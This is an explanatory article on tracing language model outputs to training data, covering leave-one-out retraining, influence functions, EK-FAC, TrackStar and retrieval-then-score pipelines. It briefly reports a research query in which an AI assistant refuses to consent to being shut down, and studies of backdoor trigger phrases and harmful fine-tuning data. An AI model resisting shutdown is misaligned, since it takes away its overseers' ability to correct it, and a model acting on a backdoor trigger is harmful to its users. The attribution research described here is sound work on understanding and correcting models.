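# Tracing language model behaviour to training data with retrieval and influence estimation

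## What it means to trace a model's behaviour to its training data

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples account for what a machine learning model does. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can have billions of training examples. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a false date or refused a harmless request would want a short list of the examples responsible. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea back to earlier work on linear regression, where researchers looked for the single outlying data point that had distorted the fitted line.

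*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four things one might trace an output to: the training data, the model that wrote the text, the parts of the network that produced it, and any outside material in the model's input. A web page that a chatbot looked up while answering belongs to the last group, and is much easier to find than a page that shaped the model months earlier.

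### How training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge mixture of web pages, code, papers and other text. Mid-training follows on a smaller, more selective mixture. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as a bridge to the later stages, strengthening skills such as mathematics and coding while preserving general competence. Developers use the name loosely, however. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning,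 in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in example conversations. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely.

The stages of training differ enormously in size. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data from every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, plus an extra stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo recipe for post-training, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. For an earlier model, OLMo 2, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents across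 all stages, with post-training supplying roughly one token in 2,900. What counts as one training example also changes between stages, from a passage to a conversation to a pair of answers.

During pretraining, the number that training tries to reduce is the loss. For a text z made up of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, it is

L(z) = −[log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + log p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.8 contributes a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30 (the logarithms are natural ones). Some researchers average over the tokens instead of adding them up. For fine-tuning examples it is common to count only the tokens of the answer and leave out the prompt.

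The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A basic training step moves the parameters a little way in the direction opposite to the gradient. *Select or Project* (2026) describes an example's gradient as encoding how a training step on that example would adapt the parameters. Gradients are useful for attribution because, if the gradients of two texts point in similar directions, a small step on one will tend to lower the loss on the other.

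A query is a prompt together with the model output that the investigator wants to trace to training data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) measure the log-probability of the output given the prompt and look for training text that raises it. The output need not be true or desirable. In one of their queries, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down.

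### Three meanings of "where did this come from?"

Suppose a user asks a model where Marie Curie was born, and the model outputs "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Suppose also that the training corpus is unrealistically small, with just six documents.

| | Document | Same text as the output? | Supports the claim? | How it might have changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." | Yes | Yes | Contains the output word for word |
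| B | "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize came into the world in what is now Poland's capital." | No | Yes, with background knowledge | Gives the fact in other words |
| C | A page on Curie's research, without her birthplace | Only her name | No | Strengthens associations with her name |
| D | A page on the districts and bridges of Warsaw | Only the city's name | No | Makes "Warsaw" a likelier word |
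| E | "Anna Nowak was born in Kraków." | Only "was born in" | No | Reinforces the sentence form |
| F | Instructions for mending a bicycle tyre | No | No | No obvious route |

The user may want to know which documents contain the same text as the answer. Software can find them quickly by matching strings, even at full scale. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, searches trillions of tokens of training data for verbatim stretches of an answer and keeps the long and unusual ones, which takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. In the toy corpus it would pick out A. The match with E is too short and ordinary to mean much. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output, or even as evidence for it. For example, a page containing the sentence "the quiz wrongly claimed that Marie Curie was born in Vienna" matches a false statement exactly but does not support it.

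Tracing can also mean finding the documents that support the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution. A source corroborates an output if it contains the same words, or if the output is a valid paraphrase of it or logically follows from it. A and B both qualify, but B only for a reader who can work out who the first female laureate was and which city is Poland's capital. It is hard to decide how much outside knowledge to allow. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Their main dataset mostly labels the literal statements and misses the indirect ones.

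Support does not depend on the model. If a different model produced the same sentence about Curie, A and B would support it just as well, and so would an encyclopedia that neither model had processed.

Worledge and colleagues use the term contributive attribution for identifying the documents without which a model's output would have been different or less probable. They describe two ways to define a contribution, either as a change in the loss on the output or as a change in the meaning of what the model would say. In their example of the second definition, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed if removing it would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the new answer would be "3,475,000 metres", because that means the same thing. They note that existing methods use the loss, which is easier to compute but doesn't account for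 meaning.

A could answer all three questions. B could answer the questions about support and influence, whereas C, D and E could only be influential. F probably answers none of them, but we can't confirm that by reading it, because influence depends on how training on the document affected the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that supporting and influential documents are not always the same in a real model.

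The terms used in the literature obscure these differences. Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for support and "influence" for effects on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the phrase "training data attribution" to a search for passages with similar meaning, but states that the system does not estimate the effect of removing a passage. It is therefore worth checking which question a tool answers before using it. A fact-checker needs evidence of support, while an engineer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour needs estimates of influence, because deleting documents that merely agree with the output may leave the behaviour intact. For investigating memorisation, Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for a source that matches the output exactly and was also highly influential.

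### Removing one example and retraining

The simplest definition of influence is the leave-one-out counterfactual. Train a model on the whole corpus and measure its loss on the query. Remove one example, train again from the start in the same way, and measure the loss again. The influence of example z on query q is the difference:

influence(z, q) = L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters after training on all the data, and θ₋z for the parameters after training without z. A positive value means z helped produce the output, since the loss is higher without it. A negative value means z made the output less likely. Researchers often call these examples proponents and opponents, respectively.

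Here are some invented results for the toy corpus, with the loss taken over the whole output:

| Document removed | Probability of the output | Loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.223 | |
| A | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.288 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.134 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.301 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.261 | 0.038 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.236 | 0.013 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.000 |

In this scenario, the notice about Anna Nowak matters more than the paraphrase about Curie because the model relied heavily on the sentence form. But E also makes "Kraków" more likely after "was born in", and if that effect had dominated, E would have been an opponent.

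Leave-one-out influence is easy to understand and applies to any kind of model, but it is impractical for large ones. Measuring it for n examples takes n + 1 training runs, which for OLMo 2 would mean more than three billion. The results are also noisy. Two runs on identical data can give different predictions because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary, and this noise could easily hide a difference as small as C's 0.013. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Influence functions exist largely to avoid all this retraining, and they estimate the effect from gradients instead.

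Redundancy is a problem with the definition itself, so more computing power would not remove it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same fact about Curie and observe that a real corpus may state it in dozens of differently worded articles. Removing any one article leaves the fact in the others, so each article's leave-one-out influence may be close to zero, even though removing them all may leave the model unable to answer correctly. Researchers therefore also consider group influence, the effect of removing a set of examples together. For related examples, it is generally larger than the sum of the individual effects, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd.

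### From a query to a ranked list

Since nobody can retrain a large model billions of times, a common approach has two stages. First, a search engine finds training examples that resemble a query in wording or meaning. An influence method, which takes too much computation to run on the whole corpus for every query, then scores and ranks these candidates. Grosse and colleagues used this approach in some of their experiments, with 10,000 candidates per query. To check the result, the investigator removes the top-ranked examples, retrains the model, and sees whether the behaviour weakens. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes such a check. Its training data contain planted errors, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The test removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each error, retrains on the rest, and counts how often the false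 answer still appears.

Researchers often skip retraining and instead compare a ranking with a list of documents already labelled correct. Recall@k, one of two standard measures, is the share of the correct documents that appear in the top k places. Suppose a search for the words of the Curie output ranks the toy corpus A, C, D, E, B, F. If the correct documents are the supporting ones, A and B, Recall@4 is 1/2, because B is fifth. If they are the two most influential ones, A and E, it is 1.

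Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first correct document for each query. It is the average of 1 divided by that rank over all the queries. The Curie ranking scores 1, since A is correct and comes first. If a second query has its first correct document in fourth place, it scores 1/4, and the MRR over the two queries is 0.625.

Papers define recall differently, so published figures need some care. Chang and colleagues use Recall@10 for the proportion of queries with at least one supporting document in the top ten. By this more lenient definition, the Curie query would already succeed at k = 1. Under the stricter definition, a query with many correct documents cannot score well at a small k. In one synthetic test by Akyürek and colleagues, 99.5% of a method's top ten results were correct, but its Recall@10 was only about 8% because each fact had dozens of correct examples.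 Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting k equal to the number of correct documents, so a perfect ranking always scores 1.

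## How the influence of a training example is estimated

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining using only the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. The method estimates how a tiny change in an example's weight in training, rather than its deletion, would shift the trained parameters, and how that shift would change the loss on the query.

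### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise J, the average loss over n training examples. Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises this instead:

J(θ) + ε L(z; θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Setting it to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which has the same effect as removing z. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this to get from leave-one-out retraining to the influence function.

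At a minimum the gradient is zero. If ∇J is the gradient of the average loss and g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the new parameters must satisfy

∇J + ε g(z) = 0

When ε changes, the parameters have to shift until the two terms cancel again. The size of the shift depends on how quickly ∇J changes as the parameters move. The Hessian matrix H records this. It has one row and one column for every parameter, and its entries are the second derivatives of J, so it describes the curvature of the loss. Differentiating the condition at ε = 0 gives

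H (dθ/dε) + g(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

The loss on the query changes at the rate g(q) · dθ/dε, where g(q) is the gradient of the query's loss. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Taking ε = −1/n, for removal, gives

L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ) ≈ (1/n) g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The left side is the leave-one-out influence. Since 1/n is the same for every example and cannot affect a ranking, researchers usually drop it:

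score(z, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The query gradient g(q) describes how sensitive the query's loss is to each parameter, and the training gradient g(z) describes how training on z moves each parameter. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the data. Where the average loss curves steeply along a parameter, moving that parameter would make the model much worse on other examples, so removing z shifts it only a little.

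A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z is a proponent, as in the leave-one-out definition. Published formulas often have a minus sign in front. Koh and Liang calculated how adding weight to an example changes the loss, so their proponents have negative scores. Grosse and colleagues also use a minus sign, but they measure the change in the output's log-probability, which is the negative of the loss, so their proponents have positive scores.

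The approximation can be checked on a model whose only parameter is a guess at the typical value of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from the guess, so training gives the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 would move the guess by −6/4, to 2.5. Retraining without 10 gives 2. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because removing one example out of four is not a tiny change in weight. With a million numbers, the error would be negligible.

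### What the curvature correction changes

For example, a model with two parameters might have a query gradient of (2, 1) and a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian then means dividing its first component by 4 and its second by 0.5.

| Candidate | Gradient | Plain dot product with the query | Score after curvature correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 = 6 | (2 × 3) / 4 = 1.5 |
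| B | (0, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | (1 × 1) / 0.5 = 2 |

A looks six times as influential as B before the correction, but B is more influential after it. Removing A would shift the first parameter by only 0.75/n, because the other examples constrain it strongly, while removing B would shift the second parameter by 2/n. The query is twice as sensitive to the first parameter, but this is not enough to offset the smaller shift.

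### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues point out that one only needs the product of the inverse with a vector. Computing H⁻¹ g(q) first, once per query, leaves only a dot product to do for each training example. An older algorithm, LiSSA, approximates H⁻¹ g(q) by repeatedly correcting an estimate, but it often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

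In a neural network, the curvature in some directions is zero or negative, so the inverse may not exist or may give meaningless results. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the matrix. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the example above, λ = 0.1 gives A a score of 1.46 and B 1.67, while λ = 1 gives A 1.2 and B 0.67, which puts A ahead again. The order switches at λ = 0.2, and as λ increases, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product.

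Researchers also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. G never has negative curvature, so G plus damping always has an inverse. For language models, G also equals the Fisher information matrix, which researchers can estimate from gradients alone by sampling the next token from the model's predictions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies this equality as the reason researchers can use approximations devised for the Fisher matrix.

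### EK-FAC

The most important of those approximations is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). It ignores interactions between parameters in different layers, which reduces G to one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries.

Each weight's gradient is the product of an activation entering the layer and an error signal coming back from its outputs, or a sum of such products if the text has several tokens. K-FAC assumes that activations and error signals are statistically independent. The block is then a combination, called a Kronecker product, of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. These have two million entries in total, and inverting them is enough to invert the whole block.

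The independence assumption distorts K-FAC's estimate of the amount of curvature. For example, an input that is rarely active may also rarely coincide with a large error signal, and K-FAC cannot represent that link. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. To apply the damped inverse to a vector, one expresses the vector in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back.

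Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. Fitting it takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. It also needs extra memory for each layer, at least three times what the layer's weights take up. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues reduced this by also ignoring some interactions within each layer. For simplicity, they calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers as fixed, so their scores leave out any influence that passes through attention weights.

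In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that attribution generally improved as the curvature matrix became more accurate. This wasn't obvious in advance, since the influence formula is itself an approximation. They used small networks that classify images of handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times per setting to measure the real effects of removing data. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed in order by the block-diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for between 41% and 60% of the total approximation error, depending on how long the networks were trained.

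In their experiments, when training stopped early, after only 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused under 4% of the approximation error but about 72% of the fall in attribution quality. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models, because the experiments included no transformers. Sindlinger and colleagues, who did use language models, found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC for their main results.

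### Shrinking the gradients

Even with a good approximation of the curvature, estimating influence still requires the training gradients. Computing them for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and storing them takes a lot of space. *Select or Project* gives the size of one gradient as about 4.7 GB for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, so the gradients for a thousand fine-tuning examples would fill nearly five terabytes.

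Random projection reduces the storage by multiplying each gradient by a matrix of random numbers with far fewer rows than columns, which produces a much shorter vector. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that dot products between the short vectors stay close, on average, to those between the original gradients. Each training example's short vector can be reused for every later query. A single projection matrix for a whole model of this size would take petabytes, so in practice each part of the network has its own smaller one.

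*Select or Project* compares projecting the gradients with keeping only those of a few well-chosen parts of the network. When the task was to match a rewritten example to its original, the selected gradients worked better than either the projected or the full gradients. The task tests whether gradients can be used to identify related texts, which is necessary but not sufficient for good attribution.

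*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, avoids building some gradients. It stores the activations and error signals separately and calculates exact gradient dot products from them. For a text of 100 tokens and a layer of 1,000 by 1,000, it stores 200,000 numbers instead of a million, but the saving disappears for long texts. In speed tests, the library ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors, although each test scored only 512 training sequences.

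### From TracIn to TrackStar

Influence functions were not the only starting point for today's methods. Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn in 2020, and it follows the training process instead of analysing its end point. A basic training step on example z moves the parameters by −η g(z), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The query's loss therefore falls by about η g(q) · g(z). Adding up these amounts over all the steps that used z gives its total contribution:

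TracIn(z, q) = sum over steps on z of η g(q) · g(z)

TracIn requires gradients computed with the parameters from each training step. Since large models aren't saved at every step, users sum the dot products over a few saved checkpoints. Many use only the final checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to comparing gradients without a curvature correction.

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) combines random projection with a curvature correction. It projects the gradients first, then estimates curvature from the autocorrelation matrix of the projected vectors (the average products of pairs of their entries), which is small enough to invert. TRAK worked well on smaller problems, but Chang and colleagues found that it failed on a large one. Their version had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors, and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

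Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar for this larger scale. For each text, whether query or training example, it computes

v(z) = R^(−1/2) P [g(z) / √V]

and then divides v(z) by its own length. The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. V, P and R are the optimizer correction, the random projection and the curvature matrix. Each part repairs a particular fault.

| Part | What it does | Fault that it repairs |
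|---|---|---|
| Optimizer correction, √V | Divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size | A few parameters with unusually large gradients dominate every score |
| Random projection, P | Shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers | Full gradients are too large to store |
| Mixed curvature matrix, R | Plays down directions that are common among training examples or queries | Examples that merely resemble the wording of the task rank highly |
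| Unit normalisation | Gives every vector length 1 | Long or unusual texts with large gradients rank highly for many queries |

The optimizer, the algorithm that carries out the training steps, already tracks the typical size of each parameter's gradient, so obtaining V takes little extra computation. The correction has to come before projection because projection mixes the parameters together, and they can then no longer be adjusted individually. Multiplying both the query and the training vector by R^(−1/2) is equivalent to using R⁻¹ once, as in the influence formula.

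TrackStar introduced the mixing in R. If all the queries have the form "X is located in the following country", their gradients have a lot in common because of this wording, and a training passage that merely has similar wording can score highly. TrackStar therefore takes a weighted average of two curvature matrices, one from training examples and one from queries, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the queries. Chang and colleagues chose these weights so that the correction would downweight roughly the 1,000 strongest task-specific directions.

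In the two-parameter example, if A were a much longer text with gradient (30, 0), its corrected score would rise from 1.5 to 15, well above B's. With unit normalisation, A scores 0.58 at either length and B scores 0.82. When Chang and colleagues tested the parts of the method one by one, normalisation made the largest difference. However, a normalised score only ranks examples and no longer estimates how much the loss would rise if one of them were missing.

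TrackStar also differs from EK-FAC in how it estimates curvature. Its matrix uses gradients for the tokens that actually appear in the text, whereas EK-FAC uses gradients for tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that using the actual tokens only loosely approximates the true curvature of the loss.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The derivation assumes the model is at the minimum of its training loss. Developers stop training large models well before that point to save money and avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, so the equation at the start of the derivation does not hold.

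The minimum should also be unique. A large network can usually produce the same outputs with many different parameter settings, so the loss has flat directions, where the curvature is zero. H is then singular, so it has no inverse and the formula has no single answer.

Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix make the calculation possible, but they change the quantity it estimates. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This describes how the finished model would change if one adjusted the weight of z while penalising changes to the model's other outputs and movement of its parameters. The λ from damping sets the strength of the second penalty. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this function rather than against retraining from scratch, and did not settle how well the function reflects what happens in training.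 They expect it not to capture large reorganisations inside a network, because it only covers small changes near the final parameters.

Using only the final checkpoint can also underestimate the influence of examples that mattered early in training. If a model learned early on that Munich is in Germany, texts about Munich may have small gradients by the end of training. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their top results for some very common facts include few supporting documents. A method called unrolled differentiation avoids the problem by tracing an example's effect through every later training step. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method tends to work better than influence functions but requires more computation. Newer methods such as SOURCE and AdamW-influence use approximations to reduce the computation.

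Random variation between training runs makes it harder to compare influence estimates with real retraining. Earlier studies found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out results poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this does not show the estimates are wrong, because the noise between runs can hide the effect of removing one example. They propose predicting how the whole range of possible outcomes would change. In one of their small experiments, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends this approach to large language models with a method that needs no Hessian.

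Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a better theoretical reason to use the formula. They prove that the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component in the flat directions. Their proof allows the loss to have many minima, unlike the classical derivation. In a small regression problem, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. The proof still requires training to settle into a minimum, so it gives limited support for using the formula on a language model whose training stopped early.

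None of these methods accounts for redundant examples. The estimated influence of a group is the sum of its members' scores, so it can be close to zero even when removing the whole group would affect the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a small language model learns grammar, lists this problem among its limitations. It checked its scores against 270 models trained with different groups of data removed, but warns that the scores do not necessarily predict the size of a removal's effect.

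### Li and colleagues' critique

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on small datasets where they expected to know which examples were influential. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

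In one test, the dataset contained 20 harmful examples among harmless ones, and the query was a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model. In another, each query belonged to a class, such as an emotion or a type of arithmetic problem, and the right examples were from the same class. The last test used backdoors, trigger phrases that make a model respond harmfully, and the right examples contained the same trigger as the query.

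The table shows how often each method's choice of most influential example was correct for Llama 2. "Plain gradients" uses gradients without curvature correction. DataInf is a fast approximation of the influence function, and representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on two texts.

| Test | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
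| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical changes | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One backdoor trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

It is reasonable to doubt that examples of the expected kind are the most influential in the emotion and grammar tests, but this doubt is weak for the harmful data. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. Yet DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper as the most influential example for a query about insider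 trading.

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures, the first of which is damping. They argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned language model has curvature in relatively few directions, so λ dominates and the damped inverse does little more than multiply everything by 1/λ. The close match between LiSSA and plain gradients in the table supports this for the methods they tested, which did not include EK-FAC. The argument is less convincing in general, because query gradients may lie almost entirely in the directions with curvature, as they did in the regression problem that Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied. A small enough λ would leave the correction in those directions largely intact.

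Another reason they give is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The gradient methods' accuracy was unstable during training, while representation similarity stayed reliable. This instability fits with the theoretical problems above, and later work has not removed it.

Their most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. However, the influence formula multiplies the movement by the query gradient, so it accounts for direction as well as distance. In the two-parameter example, moving the first parameter by one unit changes the query's loss by about 2, while moving the second by the same distance changes it by only about 1.

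Later pretraining experiments are more favourable. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. For queries that only the model with the full data got right, they checked whether influence methods could find the sentences withheld from the other model. K-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar was best for facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. The curvature correction therefore made a difference here, although they trained only one pair of models per setting and could not measure random variation.

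The same experiments support part of the criticism. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the relevant pattern, but for facts no method exceeded 35%. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite fine-tuning experiments by Jaburi and colleagues in which EK-FAC often did no better than uncorrected gradients. Li and colleagues had found much the same with LiSSA.

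Plain gradients can also fail on text the model wrote itself, which is what an investigator usually wants to trace. In *Select or Project*, the full gradient identified the original of a paraphrased training example among five candidates 99.3% of the time. When the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, accuracy fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The original example may have had little influence on some of those answers, so the method may not be responsible for the whole drop.

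The choice of what to measure may also be at fault. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that using the loss on a piece of text tends to retrieve training examples about its general subject. When Kowal and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of the specific trait they wanted to trace, they found the relevant examples more directly.

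## Narrowing the corpus to candidates before scoring

An influence method needs the gradient of every training example it scores, so scoring a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues estimated that this would cost millions of dollars for the large models of 2023, and a simple implementation would repeat the calculation for each new query. Curvature, the other computationally demanding part of the formula, is less of an obstacle. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) had to estimate more than 300 billion numbers to describe the curvature of their models, but the document gradients were still the bottleneck.

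*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 100,000 documents for one query with EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 graphics processors, for a model with only about a billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's, would take the same processors more than three and a half years, while scoring 10,000 documents would take six minutes.

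### The two-stage pipeline

The two-stage pipeline searches first, so that the influence method has only a few thousand examples to score. For a query q, it works like this:

1. A search engine compares q with every training example and passes on the k most similar ones. These form the candidate set, C.
2. An influence method computes score(z, q) for each example z in C.
3. The pipeline sorts C by influence and returns the top m examples.

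For a corpus of N examples, this takes N cheap comparisons and k gradients, instead of N gradients.

Candidate recall measures what the search loses. If T is the set of the m most influential examples in the whole corpus, then

candidate recall = (number of examples in both T and C) / m

In the toy corpus about Marie Curie, the search by shared words ranked the documents A, C, D, E, B, F, while leave-one-out retraining ranked them A, E, D, B, C, F. With k = 3, the candidates are A, C and D, and the pipeline returns them in the order A, D, C. D ranks second because the candidates omit E, the second most influential document. Candidate recall for the top two is therefore 1/2. Raising k to 4 would include E.

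A better influence method would not help, because the second stage never scores E. The output also doesn't show that anything is missing. The pipeline therefore gives the most influential examples only among those that resemble the query, and the final list can never contain a larger share of T than the candidate set does. Suppose a search keeps the single most influential example for 30% of queries, and the influence method then ranks it first for 90% of those queries. The pipeline finds it for 27% of all queries, and a perfect influence method would raise this only to 30%.

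Researchers measure candidate recall against the influence method's own ranking of a full dataset, not against retraining. Recall therefore shows how much of that ranking the search preserves, but not whether the ranking is correct.

### FastIF

In *FASTIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of narrowing for influence functions in language processing. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on about 390,000 examples from the MultiNLI dataset. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained only about 14.7 million of BERT's parameters, but finding the most influential examples for a single prediction still took more than two hours.

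FastIF selects the k training examples whose final internal representations in BERT are nearest to the query's. It also estimates the curvature term using LiSSA algorithm settings that need less computation, and can divide the work between several processors. The table shows the average time per query.

| Candidates | Original curvature step, one processor | Faster curvature step, one processor | Faster curvature step, four processors |
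|---|---|---|---|
| All 390,000 | Over 2 hours | | |
| 10,000 | 14.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10.9 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The reduction from over two hours to about 1.5 minutes combines all three changes. The search alone gives roughly a tenfold speed-up. With the original curvature step, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates adds 3.8 minutes, or about 0.025 seconds per additional example. At that rate, 390,000 examples would take about 2.7 hours, which is consistent with the time for the full dataset. The curvature step therefore took up most of the 10.9 minutes for 1,000 candidates, and narrowing the search further would have saved little time.

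Guo and colleagues also scored the full training set, so they could count how many of the most influential examples the search kept. It kept close to 60% of them with 50,000 candidates and 20% with 5,000. The fastest run used only the nearest 1,000 candidates, all of which are among the nearest 5,000, so it can't have kept more than about 20%.

Two other results from the paper look more reassuring. The fast scores had a correlation of more than 99% with the full ones, but this covers only examples with both scores, so it does not reflect what the search left out. The retraining test is more informative. Guo and colleagues removed up to 100 examples and retrained, and removing the fast method's choices changed the loss about as much as removing the full method's. A search can apparently miss most of the top examples and still find others with a similar effect. That is enough for correcting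 a model, but not for identifying which examples mattered most.

The search also tended to have lower recall for examples that had pushed BERT towards its prediction than for those that had pushed it away, whether or not the prediction was correct. Investigators usually want to find the first kind.

### Candidate recall with language models

Anders and colleagues made a similar measurement with six small language models. They wrote 100 prompts on varied topics with Google's Gemini and had each model complete them. For each resulting query, they ranked 100,000 documents twice, once by EK-FAC influence and once by BM25, the standard formula for search by shared words. They ignored the sign of the influence scores, so a document that made the output much less likely also counted as influential.

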